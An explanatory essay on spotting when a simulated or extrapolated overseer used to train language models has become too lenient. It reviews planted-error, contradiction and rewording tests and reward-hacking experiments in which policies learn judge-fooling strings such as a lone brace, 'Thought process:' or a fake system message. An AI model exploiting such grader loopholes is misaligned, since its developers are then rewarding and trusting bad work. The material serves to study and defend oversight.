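# Detecting when a simulated overseer has become too easy to satisfy

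## What an extrapolated overseer is and what makes it lenient

Developers train most language models partly on judgments of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade a model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the grades. The first model, called the *policy*, then learns to produce answers that the reward model grades highly. Developers use predicted grades because a program can grade millions of answers, far more than a team of people could. A *simulated overseer* is any model's prediction of how some evaluator, human or not, would judge an answer, when that prediction is used to train a policy.

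The simulated evaluator need not exist. If the verdicts in the training data come from people of differing skill, a developer can ask the model for the verdict of someone more skilled than any of them. A model used this way is an *extrapolated overseer*. It may judge better than anyone who supplied its data, but it may also pass answers that a real expert would reject or that later events would show to be wrong. An overseer is *lenient* when it accepts bad answers from the current policy more often than the intended use can tolerate. Leniency is hard to detect because more answers pass both when the overseer is lenient and when the policy improves.

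### Why anyone would train on a predicted evaluator

Part of the reason is that expert judgment is expensive. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares reward models with the metrics researchers use to score generated text, and notes that both already outperform non-expert raters in many cases. Only the best annotations can improve them further, so buying more ordinary ones does little, and people qualified to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire.

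On some tasks, paying more would not help because no available person can judge the work well enough. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike reduces the problem to a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a statement is true or whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. There is a true answer, but the trainer has only proxies for it. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns, Leike, Sutskever, Wu and others, makes the same point. It says that future models may behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably, which would leave people able to supervise them only weakly. If extrapolation worked, a developer could buy ordinary verdicts and train on expert verdicts extrapolated from them.

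### Building one

The developer starts with a set of records, each containing a question, an answer, a pass or fail verdict, and the identity of the labeler who gave the verdict. The developer then needs to estimate how reliable each labeler is, usually without a set of correct verdicts to compare theirs against.

A current method for that is REALM, from Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*. It learns one number per labeler, β, between 0 and 1, at the same time as it fine-tunes the model. For a question Q with K possible labels, it treats the label that labeler i gives as a mixture:

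Pr(label = y | Q, i) = βᵢ · p(y | Q) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

Here p(y | Q) is the model's prediction. A labeler with β = 1 always draws from that prediction, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. On a pass/fail task, where K = 2, a labeler with β = 0.8 agrees with a correct model 90% of the time (0.8 plus half of the other 0.2). Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible, so labels from erratic labelers gradually influence the model less.

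This works well on labels from real crowds. In one test, workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and half of the workers agreed with the reference label barely more often than chance. With a single label per comment, a REALM model reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels and 96.3% for training on the reference labels.

Pass/fail verdicts are nonetheless the worst case for the method. With only two labels, the random guess and the model's prediction look much alike, which makes β hard to estimate. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, a simulated labeler who was right 90% of the time received a β of only 0.28. The other two labelers in that simulation were right only 10% of the time, so they mostly agreed with each other on the wrong answer. Under the formula, an idealized model that has learned the truth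 and gives weight only to the good labeler has an average loss of about 0.57 per label, while one that has learned the exact opposite and gives weight to the two bad labelers has a lower loss, about 0.45. REALM still scored 76% with the largest model while ordinary fine-tuning fell to 26%, presumably because the pretrained model already favoured true answers and the β values adapted fast enough to preserve that. When Ghiasvand and colleagues slowed the learning of β, the mid-sized model dropped to about 41%, below chance.

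So a reliability score learned without reference verdicts measures agreement with whatever pattern best explains the labels. If most labelers share a misconception, those who hold it most consistently can get the highest scores, and a developer who then raises the reliability setting strengthens the misconception. There is also only one β per labeler (or one per task, in an extended version), although a person may judge arithmetic well and legal reasoning badly.

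REALM discards the β values once training ends. An extrapolated overseer keeps reliability as an input, so that the same model can predict a weak labeler or a strong one on request. Chess programs that imitate people offer the clearest picture of this. The model Maia-2, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines, predicts the move that a human of a given rating would make, mistakes included. It has eleven rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and the researchers can change the band while the position and the model's weights stay fixed. Other chess models use a continuous scale. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), learns one vector for "weak" and one for "strong" and represents a player with rating k as a blend of the two:

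e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

The blend solves the problem of having few games at any exact rating, and it accounts for a 5-point difference meaning less than a 500-point difference. Maia-3 does the same with a scale that runs to 5000, far above any human player. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes skill in Maia-3 as "a walk along a single straight line".

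It is less clear whether judgments of text line up so neatly. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce individual annotators' labels and explanations, and found that a person's habits are faint on any single item and become stable only across many. A shared model that took the annotator's identity as an input distinguished people much less well than a small add-on network trained for each person. Nobody can train an add-on for a labeler who does not exist, so an extrapolated overseer has to be a shared model, which makes this result a mild warning about conditioning.

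The last step is to choose a setting above the observed range. Allie's formula still works there. For a player rated 3500, it gives γ = −0.2, so the resulting vector is 1.2 times the "strong" vector minus 0.2 times the "weak" one. But the network was never trained on such a vector, so its response is uncertain.

Return conditioning is the closest thing to an extrapolated overseer that researchers have studied at length. A model learns from recorded behaviour tagged with the score it earned, and a user then asks for a high score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a target far above anything in the data "an extrapolation request" and notes that the training objective does not constrain the resulting behaviour. According to *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), the known guarantees hold only for targets that occur in the data,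 so the resulting behaviour does no better than the best recorded example. Experiments also give little reason to expect better results from higher targets. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried several targets on simulated walking tasks and found that the best was 0.8 times the highest recorded score on one dataset and 1.0 times on two others. Capping the target at the recorded maximum is a simple fix, but it rules out extrapolation.

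*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier findings that very high targets can also "count on luck", favouring actions that sometimes turned out very well over actions that work reliably. The counterpart among labelers would be someone who judged a handful of items and happened to get them all right. All of this work concerns agents that act, and judges may behave differently. But the underlying reason, that a training loss compares predictions with data only at settings where there are data, applies to judges too.

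### Averaging out errors, and going past them

A simulated overseer can be more accurate than each of its labelers without any extrapolation. If three labelers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and adding more labelers who make those errors doesn't improve it.

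*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the benign version. The researchers trained three chess models on human games from an online server, using only players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, without giving the models the ratings. With the temperature near zero, which makes a model play its most probable move almost every time, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. At a temperature of 1, a model that fits its data perfectly plays like the average of its sources, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such an average cannot beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the players. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions where an individual player might blunder but the group as a whole would not.

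The model with the 1500 ceiling did not surpass its data. The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Across common positions, the stronger group's games also varied less, so there was less error to cancel. The researchers describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say they have no evidence of novel reasoning.

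Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, separate three routes by which a model can outdo its sources, using invented facts and simulated experts:

- In *denoising*, experts err independently and the vote cancels the errors. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly.
- In *selection*, experts share misconceptions outside their fields, and the model still learns the right answers provided that people write more about what they know. With enough experts, accuracy came close to perfect.
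- In *generalization*, no expert knows the answer, but two experts each know half of it. The model had to join the halves, and managed it on 34% of queries, against 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it passed 60%.

All three depend on material that some labeler already has. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which an overseer would need to catch a flaw that no labeler or combination of labelers can see.

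By this distinction, REALM is a denoising method. Dropping the β values leaves the prediction of a labeler with β = 1, who may be better than anyone in the pool, but only by being free of noise. Full extrapolation predicts the verdicts of an evaluator more skilled than any labeler, and the data do not determine that prediction. Suppose the weakest labelers pass a type of flawed answer 60% of the time, somewhat better ones 40%, and the best 20%. A straight line through these rates reaches zero one step past the best labelers, but a curve that levels off at 20% just past them fits the same verdicts equally well. A trend across skill levels is also informative only about flaws that better labelers catch more often. If nobody notices a flaw, and labelers at every level pass the answer 95% of the time, there is no trend to continue, and the natural prediction for a superhuman evaluator is again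 about 95%.

The best reply is that a large model has learned a good deal that its labelers do not know. In the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns, Leike and colleagues, strong pretrained models were trained on weaker models' labels for language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and consistently did better than their supervisors. An extrapolated overseer might likewise use what it has learned when asked for a better evaluator's verdict. That is a reason for hope, but the correct verdict would then come from pretraining and from how the network happened to generalize, and the labelers' verdicts could not confirm it.

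### Predicting a belief and reporting a fact

Even when an extrapolation accurately predicts an overseer's judgment, that judgment can be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the standard formulation of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for people to understand. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given plan. An added component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It learns from people's answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure.

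Two different reporters would do perfectly in that training. A *direct translator* takes what the predicting model has learned about the vault and puts it in human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. On the easy cases, what a person would believe is true, so both reporters give the same answers. If the people ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the training data better because it copies the mistake.

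The obvious response is to simulate a better human, and Christiano and colleagues try this over several rounds. If the labels come from a person who secretly planned the tampering and so knows about it, a reporter can match them by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. If AI assistants teach the labelers new science, the reporter can simulate a person who has learned all of it. In each round, the reporter still fails when a plan exploits something that even the improved person doesn't understand, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

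An extrapolated overseer is a human simulator by design. It predicts what an imagined evaluator would conclude. Extrapolating further makes that evaluator better informed, but the overseer still predicts the evaluator's belief rather than the truth. The two might coincide if the evaluator is informed enough, but we can't tell from real labelers' verdicts whether they do, and the overseer could even be strict only where people can check it.

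In the vault example, the human simulator answers correctly while a weak AI chooses the plans, because people can follow those plans. When a stronger AI chooses them, the same reporter, with the same weights, starts giving wrong answers. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has measured this effect in an extrapolated overseer, but it explains why leniency can appear in the middle of training.

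### Pass rates, and what can hide in them

Four quantities make this precise. Let *q* be the share of the policy's answers that are good. The *true-pass rate*, *s*, is the share of good answers that the overseer accepts, and the *false-pass rate*, *f*, is the share of bad answers that it accepts. The *pass rate*, *P*, is the share of all answers that it accepts:

P = qs + (1 − q)f

A developer can see P at every step of training without extra work, but can see the other three only if someone finds out which answers are good.

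The false-pass rate f depends on both the overseer and the answers it is judging. Suppose an overseer passes 5% of bad answers that contain a plain error and 85% of bad answers that contain a well-hidden one. If one in sixteen bad answers has a well-hidden error, f is 0.1. If the policy shifts until thirteen in sixteen do, f rises to 0.7, even though the overseer's weights have not changed. Training favors this shift whenever hidden errors are easier to produce than good answers, because a pass earns the same reward either way. A frozen overseer can therefore become lenient, and a false-pass rate measured before training describes only the answers the policy was giving then.

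One proposed remedy is to keep the answers close to the overseer's data. The forum user Marie_DB describes a sketch in which simulated human judges get questions close to those in training and keep learning during deployment. But to keep learning, the judges need human verdicts on the new answers, and where the extrapolated evaluator is better than any available labeler, no labeler can give verdicts of the required quality.

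Now take a run that begins with half of the answers good (q = 0.5), s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and 90% of the passed answers are good. Some weeks later P has climbed to 0.8. If s has not changed, all of the following fit:

| State of the run | q | s | f | P | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% |
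| Later: only the answers improved | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 98% |
| Later: some of each | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Later: only the false-pass rate rose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 56% |

The last column is qs/P, the share of passed answers that are good. In the happy case, the policy has become much better and nearly everything the overseer passes is good. In the unhappy case, the policy is no better than when it started, and almost half of what passes is bad. The table leaves out the worst case, in which q falls while P rises. With q = 0.4 and f = 0.73, the pass rate is again 0.8, but most of the passed answers are bad. Whether f = 0.57 is lenient depends on the use. False passes are more acceptable in a writing aid whose user reads every draft than in a system that approves changes to a hospital's software.

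### Evidence from stand-ins

Brief searches of preprints from 2025 onward and the wider web found no experiment in which anyone built an extrapolated overseer, trained a policy against it, and compared its passes with real experts' verdicts. The available measurements come from stand-ins: language models that grade answers under instructions, reward models that predict ordinary labelers' preferences, and test suites that check whether a program runs correctly.

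To count false passes, a researcher must know which answers are bad, so the experiments use tasks where somebody does know and extend the results to hard-to-judge tasks by analogy. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* acknowledges a similar substitution in its own field, where a weak model "stands in for humans" and a strong one for the much more capable systems of the future.

The mechanism in the sixteen-answers example should carry over from such experiments, because it needs only a fixed judge and a policy whose answers change. The sizes of the effects may not carry over, because a language model that follows a grading rubric has weaknesses, such as favoring certain phrasings, that an extrapolated overseer may not share. Also, none of the stand-ins has a reliability dial set beyond its data, so their results don't include any leniency that comes from the dial.

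## Testing the overseer before training with planted, contradictory and reworded answers

Before any policy trains against an overseer, a developer can test it in three ways that need few or no expert verdicts. They can submit answers constructed to be wrong and count how many pass. They can submit several answers of which at most one can be right and check whether more than one passes. They can also submit two versions of the same answer that differ only in something that should not matter, such as wording, and compare the verdicts. These tests take so few resources that the developer can repeat them for every version of an overseer and, if the overseer is extrapolated, at every reliability setting they might use. The experiments so far have used ordinary language-model judges, reward models, forecasters and chess engines as stand-ins for simulated overseers.

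### Planted wrong answers

The easiest way to get wrong answers without an expert is to add errors to correct ones. The developer takes already confirmed solutions, such as worked exercises or programs that pass their tests, and flips a sign, drops a case or swaps two names. The share of altered solutions that the overseer accepts is its false-pass rate on that kind of error. The test should also include the unaltered solutions, because otherwise an overseer that rejects everything would get a perfect score. Solutions that are unlikely to appear in the overseer's pretraining data work better, because an overseer that has memorized the original can spot the change by comparison, which it can't do with a policy's new answers.

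Some of the broken solutions may still be right. Suppose 10% of them are, and the overseer accepts 90% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It will accept 13.5% of the set, which makes it look almost three times as lenient as it is. For this reason, all 2,400 altered answers in FBI, an earlier test suite for language-model judges, were checked by hand.

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses an AI agent for most of this work. The agent reads a judge's grading instructions, works out what the judge ought to notice, then writes edits and predicts which way each should move the score. For a judge of toxicity, one edit adds a belittling remark without swear words, and the toxicity score should not go down. A panel of language models then checks whether the edit suits the grading criterion, whether the new text contains the edit, and whether the predicted direction holds for that text. On faithfulness,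 the tests ranked 11 judge models much as human labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.852, compared with 0.100 for a rival suite that uses a fixed library of edits.

A ranking helps a developer choose between two overseers, but even the best of eleven could be too lenient for its intended use. The panel is also a limitation when the overseer is meant to be better than any available judge, because the panel can confirm only the errors it recognizes.

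Planted answers need not look like real attempts, because some language-model judges accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 such patterns on judges of mathematical answers, using 471 problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the brace on 84.7% of the problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Another recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%. All of these judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare the submission with it. Ordinary accuracy revealed little of this weakness, since the six judges whose accuracy Lyu and colleagues measured scored between 93% and 99% on the policy's real answers.

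### Exposure, and the flaw a policy finds first

Knowing what an overseer accepts does not tell a developer which flaw a policy will learn to use. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy produces it and the overseer then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates and call the product *exposure*:

exposure = (share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern) × (share of those that the overseer accepts)

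Multiplying this by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step. They hypothesized that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

The test involved training a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. Each run lasted 300 steps, and each step covered 32 problems with eight answers per problem, or 256 answers in total. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program calculated the true score by checking final answers against the reference, and this score was never given to the policy.

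Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns. So before each run, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. They rotated these rates across three versions of the policy so that every pattern was planted once at each rate. This makes the test causal, because each pattern's frequency changed between versions while the judge stayed the same.

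There were 36 main runs with seven judges. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of evaluation answers that followed it, were wrong and still passed had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to reach this level. That pattern also had the highest false-pass rate in 6 of these runs and was the one the policy produced most often in 2. In 5 runs, it led on neither measure.

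The false-pass rate was better at predicting which patterns would be exploited at all. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-pass rate did so 93.7% of the time. A developer who can measure only false-pass rates can still largely tell which patterns are safe, but may patch the wrong one first.

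Six further runs set the two factors against each other. The researchers planted only two patterns per policy, together 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure named the first exploited pattern every time. Three of the runs looked like this:

| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
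|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast of an "advanced" method | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, at step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
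| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, each winning pattern collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off, so a pattern that earned rewards twice as fast took off in about half the time. No pattern in these runs that was expected to earn fewer than 1.92 rewards per step took off within 300 steps. This threshold is specific to this setup, and a longer run would presumably lower it.

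In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer would after finding a flaw. The policy then found another pattern, which exposure had correctly predicted in three of the four runs. In the remaining run, exposure had predicted the fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time when it was accepting 26% of the policy's answers overall. GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above its group's average, so a pattern that passes barely more often than the average answer gains little. A developer can allow for this by replacing the false-pass rate in the product with the amount by which it exceeds the current pass rate. Lyu and colleagues tried a score of this kind, and it separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones slightly better than plain exposure (99.3% against 97.4%).

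The same arithmetic explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. For a group of eight answers with pass rate P, the training signal for an accepted answer is √(7(1 − P) / (8P)). This is about 1.9 at a pass rate of 20%, typical of the hard problems, and about 0.7 at 65%, typical of the easy ones. Training therefore reinforces an accepted trick more strongly when honest attempts rarely pass. This is a problem for extrapolated overseers, which are meant to judge hard questions.

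The evidence is limited to one policy with 1.5 billion parameters (small by current standards), one kind of problem, and patterns that other researchers had already published. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing, so the experiment does not show that a policy would discover these strings by itself. Exposure also describes only the starting policy. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the pattern that trailed at first later overtook the other because the judge accepted it more often. Predicting which flaw the policy will exploit first therefore does not replace measuring exploitation during training.

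Still, the method takes a developer little work, which consists of sampling a few thousand answers from the starting policy, sorting the bad ones by kind and multiplying. A pattern that does not appear in 4,000 samples probably occurs in less than 0.075% of answers. Subtler errors may not need planting, because a policy that skips a special case in 2% of its proofs already makes that error as often as the fine-tuned policy produced some of the winning patterns.

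### Answers that cannot all be right

Mutually exclusive answers can test an overseer even when nobody knows which one is right, whereas planted errors require someone to know that an answer is wrong. If an overseer passes both "the drug raised blood pressure" and "the drug lowered blood pressure" as the result of the same trial, it has passed at least one wrong answer.

Counting such passes gives a lower bound on the false-pass rate. Suppose each question comes with m answers, exactly one of them right, and the overseer judges each answer separately. On average it accepts the right one with probability s, and each of the m − 1 wrong ones with probability f. The average number of accepted answers, A, is then

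A = s + (m − 1)f

Since s cannot be more than 1,

f ≥ (A − 1) / (m − 1)

If the overseer accepts an average of 1.6 out of four contradictory answers, and at most one can be right, then its rate of accepting wrong answers, f, is at least 0.6/3, or 20%. The rate is higher if the overseer also rejects some right answers. If it accepts 90% of them (s = 0.9), f is 0.7/3, or about 23%. The bound still holds if some questions have no right answer among the four, since every pass on those is false. The result matters even if the false passes come from randomness in the overseer, because the policy is rewarded for a false pass whatever caused it.

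Averaging across questions loses some of the evidence, because a question with no accepted answers cancels out a question with two. Suppose the overseer sees 100 questions of the same type and accepts no answer on 20 of them, one on 30, two on 20 and three on 30. The average is again 1.6 accepted answers per question. But at least one pass is false on each question with two accepted answers, and at least two are false on each question with three, so at least 80 of the 300 wrong answers passed. Counted question by question, f is therefore at least 80/300, or about 27%.

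These figures describe f on answers the developer chose, and a policy may give different ones. Testing whether the overseer accepts contradictory answers from the policy itself avoids this problem and needs no planted errors or labels. Suppose that when asked the same question many times, the policy gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the overseer accepts both A and B, which contradict each other. At most one of them is right, so at least 30% of the policy's answers to this question are false passes. The lowest possible f is 60%, which occurs if A is right, because 50% of the answers are then wrong and the overseer accepts the 30% that are B.

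The overseer has to judge the answers one at a time, as it will in training. If it sees all four together, it can pick one, and the test won't show whether it would approve contradictory answers separately. The developer also has to check that the answers exclude each other, which is easy for numbers and harder for diagnoses, since a patient can have two diseases. Essays and plans seldom contradict each other outright, so the developer would have to extract specific claims from them first.

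The bound is useless when A is 1 or less. An overseer that accepts exactly one answer per question, and always a wrong one, has a false-pass rate of one third in the four-answer case, yet the bound is zero. This could easily happen if most of the labelers share a misconception, because labelers who firmly believe a wrong answer reject all the others, and the overseer can learn to do the same. A low A is therefore only weak evidence that the overseer is strict, even though a high A is good evidence that it is lenient.

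### Rewording and other changes that should not matter

Exclusive answers are one case of a more general test that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed for models whose outputs nobody can verify. They look for a relation R between inputs that forces a relation T between the true outputs. A model g is consistent with the pair if, for all inputs,

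R(x₁, …, xₙ) implies T(g(x₁), …, g(xₙ))

An overseer takes a question with an answer and gives a verdict. If several answers are mutually exclusive, it should judge at most one of them good. If they say the same thing in different words, it should give them all the same verdict. Breaking either rule proves that at least one verdict is wrong, but not which one.

Fluri and colleagues tried this first on chess, where programs have long been stronger than any person, and found that a program this strong can still make mistakes a beginner could point out. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to who is winning, yet in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions the rating moved by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% it moved by more than 0.5. In one position from a master-level game, the program's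 estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move the program had recommended. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

The language models of the time did far worse at forecasting. Rewording a question moved GPT-4's probability by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases, and GPT-3.5's in 30.8%. GPT-4 also strongly violated Bayes' rule, which relates the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other, in 58.8% of cases. These results are now mostly out of date. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether newer models gave consistent probabilities for outcomes that exclude or imply one another, and most did very well. Rewording can still change a model's answer, though. *LGMT* (2026) altered reasoning problems according to rules of formal logic and found that six language models often changed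 their verdict on whether a conclusion followed, especially when the change affected the symbols or the conclusion.

Reward models are closer to simulated overseers, and in *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect the ranking, from paraphrases and typing errors to extra quotation marks. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, and wrong ones always put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one reward model fell from over 95% to 73%, because it had been relying partly on the box. Under some of the more adversarial changes, several models did worse than chance. Of the seven models that assign a score directly, the one that originally did best lost its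 lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

An overseer's sensitivity to wording matters more in training than its average size suggests, because the policy chooses the wording. If an overseer passes a bad answer in 10% of its possible phrasings, a test with one random phrasing gives a false-pass rate of 10%. But a policy that can try ten phrasings gets at least one pass 65% of the time if the verdicts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and training will then favour whichever phrasing passed. Developers should therefore record both the average pass rate for bad answers and how often a bad answer passes in at least one of its rewordings.

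An overseer can be consistent under rewording and still be too lenient. One that passes every answer never changes its verdict when an answer is reworded, but its false-pass rate is 100%. Rewording tests detect only when an overseer treats equivalent answers differently, so they miss an overseer that is wrong about every version of an answer. Wu and colleagues make the same point about reward models, and therefore report accuracy alongside robustness.

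To try to fix the problem, the researchers trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On a set of difficult chat questions, changing the inputs then lowered accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. Part of this improvement came from a lower starting point, because accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the changed questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

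The tests should be used together, because a lenient overseer can pass some of them but not all. An overseer that accepts everything passes the rewording test, but it also accepts every planted error and all four mutually exclusive answers, which puts the bound at 100%. An overseer that rejects everything passes all three tests but fails on solutions known to be right. None of these tests can expose an overseer that shares a misconception with its testers, because it accepts only one answer, accepts it in every wording, and rejects every error the testers thought to plant.

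### Whether consistent judges are accurate ones

Consistency cannot prove accuracy, but the two might be correlated in practice. Forecasting is a good way to test this because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) gave eight language models, with and without written reasoning, questions that had resolved after their training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecast and what happened, and inconsistency partly by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's contradictory probabilities.

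Forecasters that contradicted themselves less were generally more accurate, but the strength of this link depended heavily on the type of check. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency under the betting measure and the Brier score for each check. Lower values are better on both, so a high correlation means the check is a useful guide to accuracy.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
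|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, times B given A, equals A and B together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A and B together is no likelier than either | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question, different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency under rewording, the easiest check to run, was almost no help in judging accuracy on the news questions. The most useful checks involved conditional probabilities, perhaps because a model cannot satisfy them with a stock response. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the rewording and negation checks but fails the conditional one, which would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. A developer could run a similar check on an overseer that outputs probabilities by asking how likely the first half of a proof is to be sound, how likely the second half is to be sound if the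 first is, and how likely the whole proof is to be sound. Nobody seems to have tried this on an extrapolated overseer.

Part of the correlation arises because better models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues checked this by correlating the models' Brier scores with their error rates on a general-knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second. The conditional-probability check correlated clearly more strongly with the Brier scores than the exam error rates did, but the paraphrase check was not meaningfully better than the exam on either set.

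A correlation across existing models may also disappear once someone optimizes for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions and adjusted its probabilities to remove contradictions among its answers. It became more consistent on the checks it had optimized, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. In earlier work by Fluri and colleagues, prompting GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question reduced large negation errors from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, while large paraphrase errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

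*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports more hopeful results. It describes contradictions as easy to find but hard to remove without losing accuracy, and reports that both consistency and accuracy improve when the system examines the forecaster's reasoning on each of the conflicting questions. Even so, a developer who wants to detect leniency would be prudent to keep some types of check out of the overseer's training, because passing a check means much less once the overseer has learned to satisfy it.

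### What else is in the context

An overseer's verdict can also depend on text unrelated to the answer. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked language models to check worked mathematics solutions that people had verified as correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. They inserted a finished exchange before some of the requests, in which the same model had audited and then repaired a different solution, but kept the request itself byte-for-byte identical.

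Including the earlier auditing exchange in the context reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the request. The baseline included an earlier exchange of equal length that involved no auditing, so context length alone does not explain the drop.

Fewer false alarms could mean that the model had become better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, or only that it had become less likely to raise an alarm at all. To find out which, the researchers ran the same conditions on solutions that contained errors and applied signal detection theory, which assumes that a checker has some level of suspicion about each item and raises an alarm when that level passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also reduces true ones. The threshold rose in all 15 combinations. The researchers detected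 no improvement in the model's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, although their design was less sensitive to changes in that ability.

Both the true-pass rate s and the false-pass rate f rose. With the main wording, f rose from 9.2% to 9.5%, from 9.9% to 11.5% and from 3.1% to 4.3% for the three models, while s rose by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points respectively. Mazaheri and Mazaheri consider the change beneficial at this setting because most of the false alarms it removed were plain mistakes. They read a sample of 50 false alarms by hand and found that 41 were wrong.

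This trade-off is less attractive for training a policy. If half of the policy's answers are good, the change lowers the share of good answers among those the second model passes from about 88.6% to 87.5%. The policy receives more rewards, and a slightly larger share of them is for bad work. The effect would be worse with a policy that is usually wrong.

The finding comes from three open models on one benchmark. The researchers chose them because their verdicts responded to framing, and one of the two models left out moved slightly in the opposite direction. Enabling step-by-step reasoning on two of the models cut their false alarms by two thirds or more, but the earlier exchange still reduced the remainder by a similar proportion. The same shift may not appear in every overseer. A developer can test the overseer in the same context it will have during training, including any earlier verdicts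 that stay in memory. If the test uses a fresh context and training uses a long one, the test measures f at a threshold that the policy will never face.

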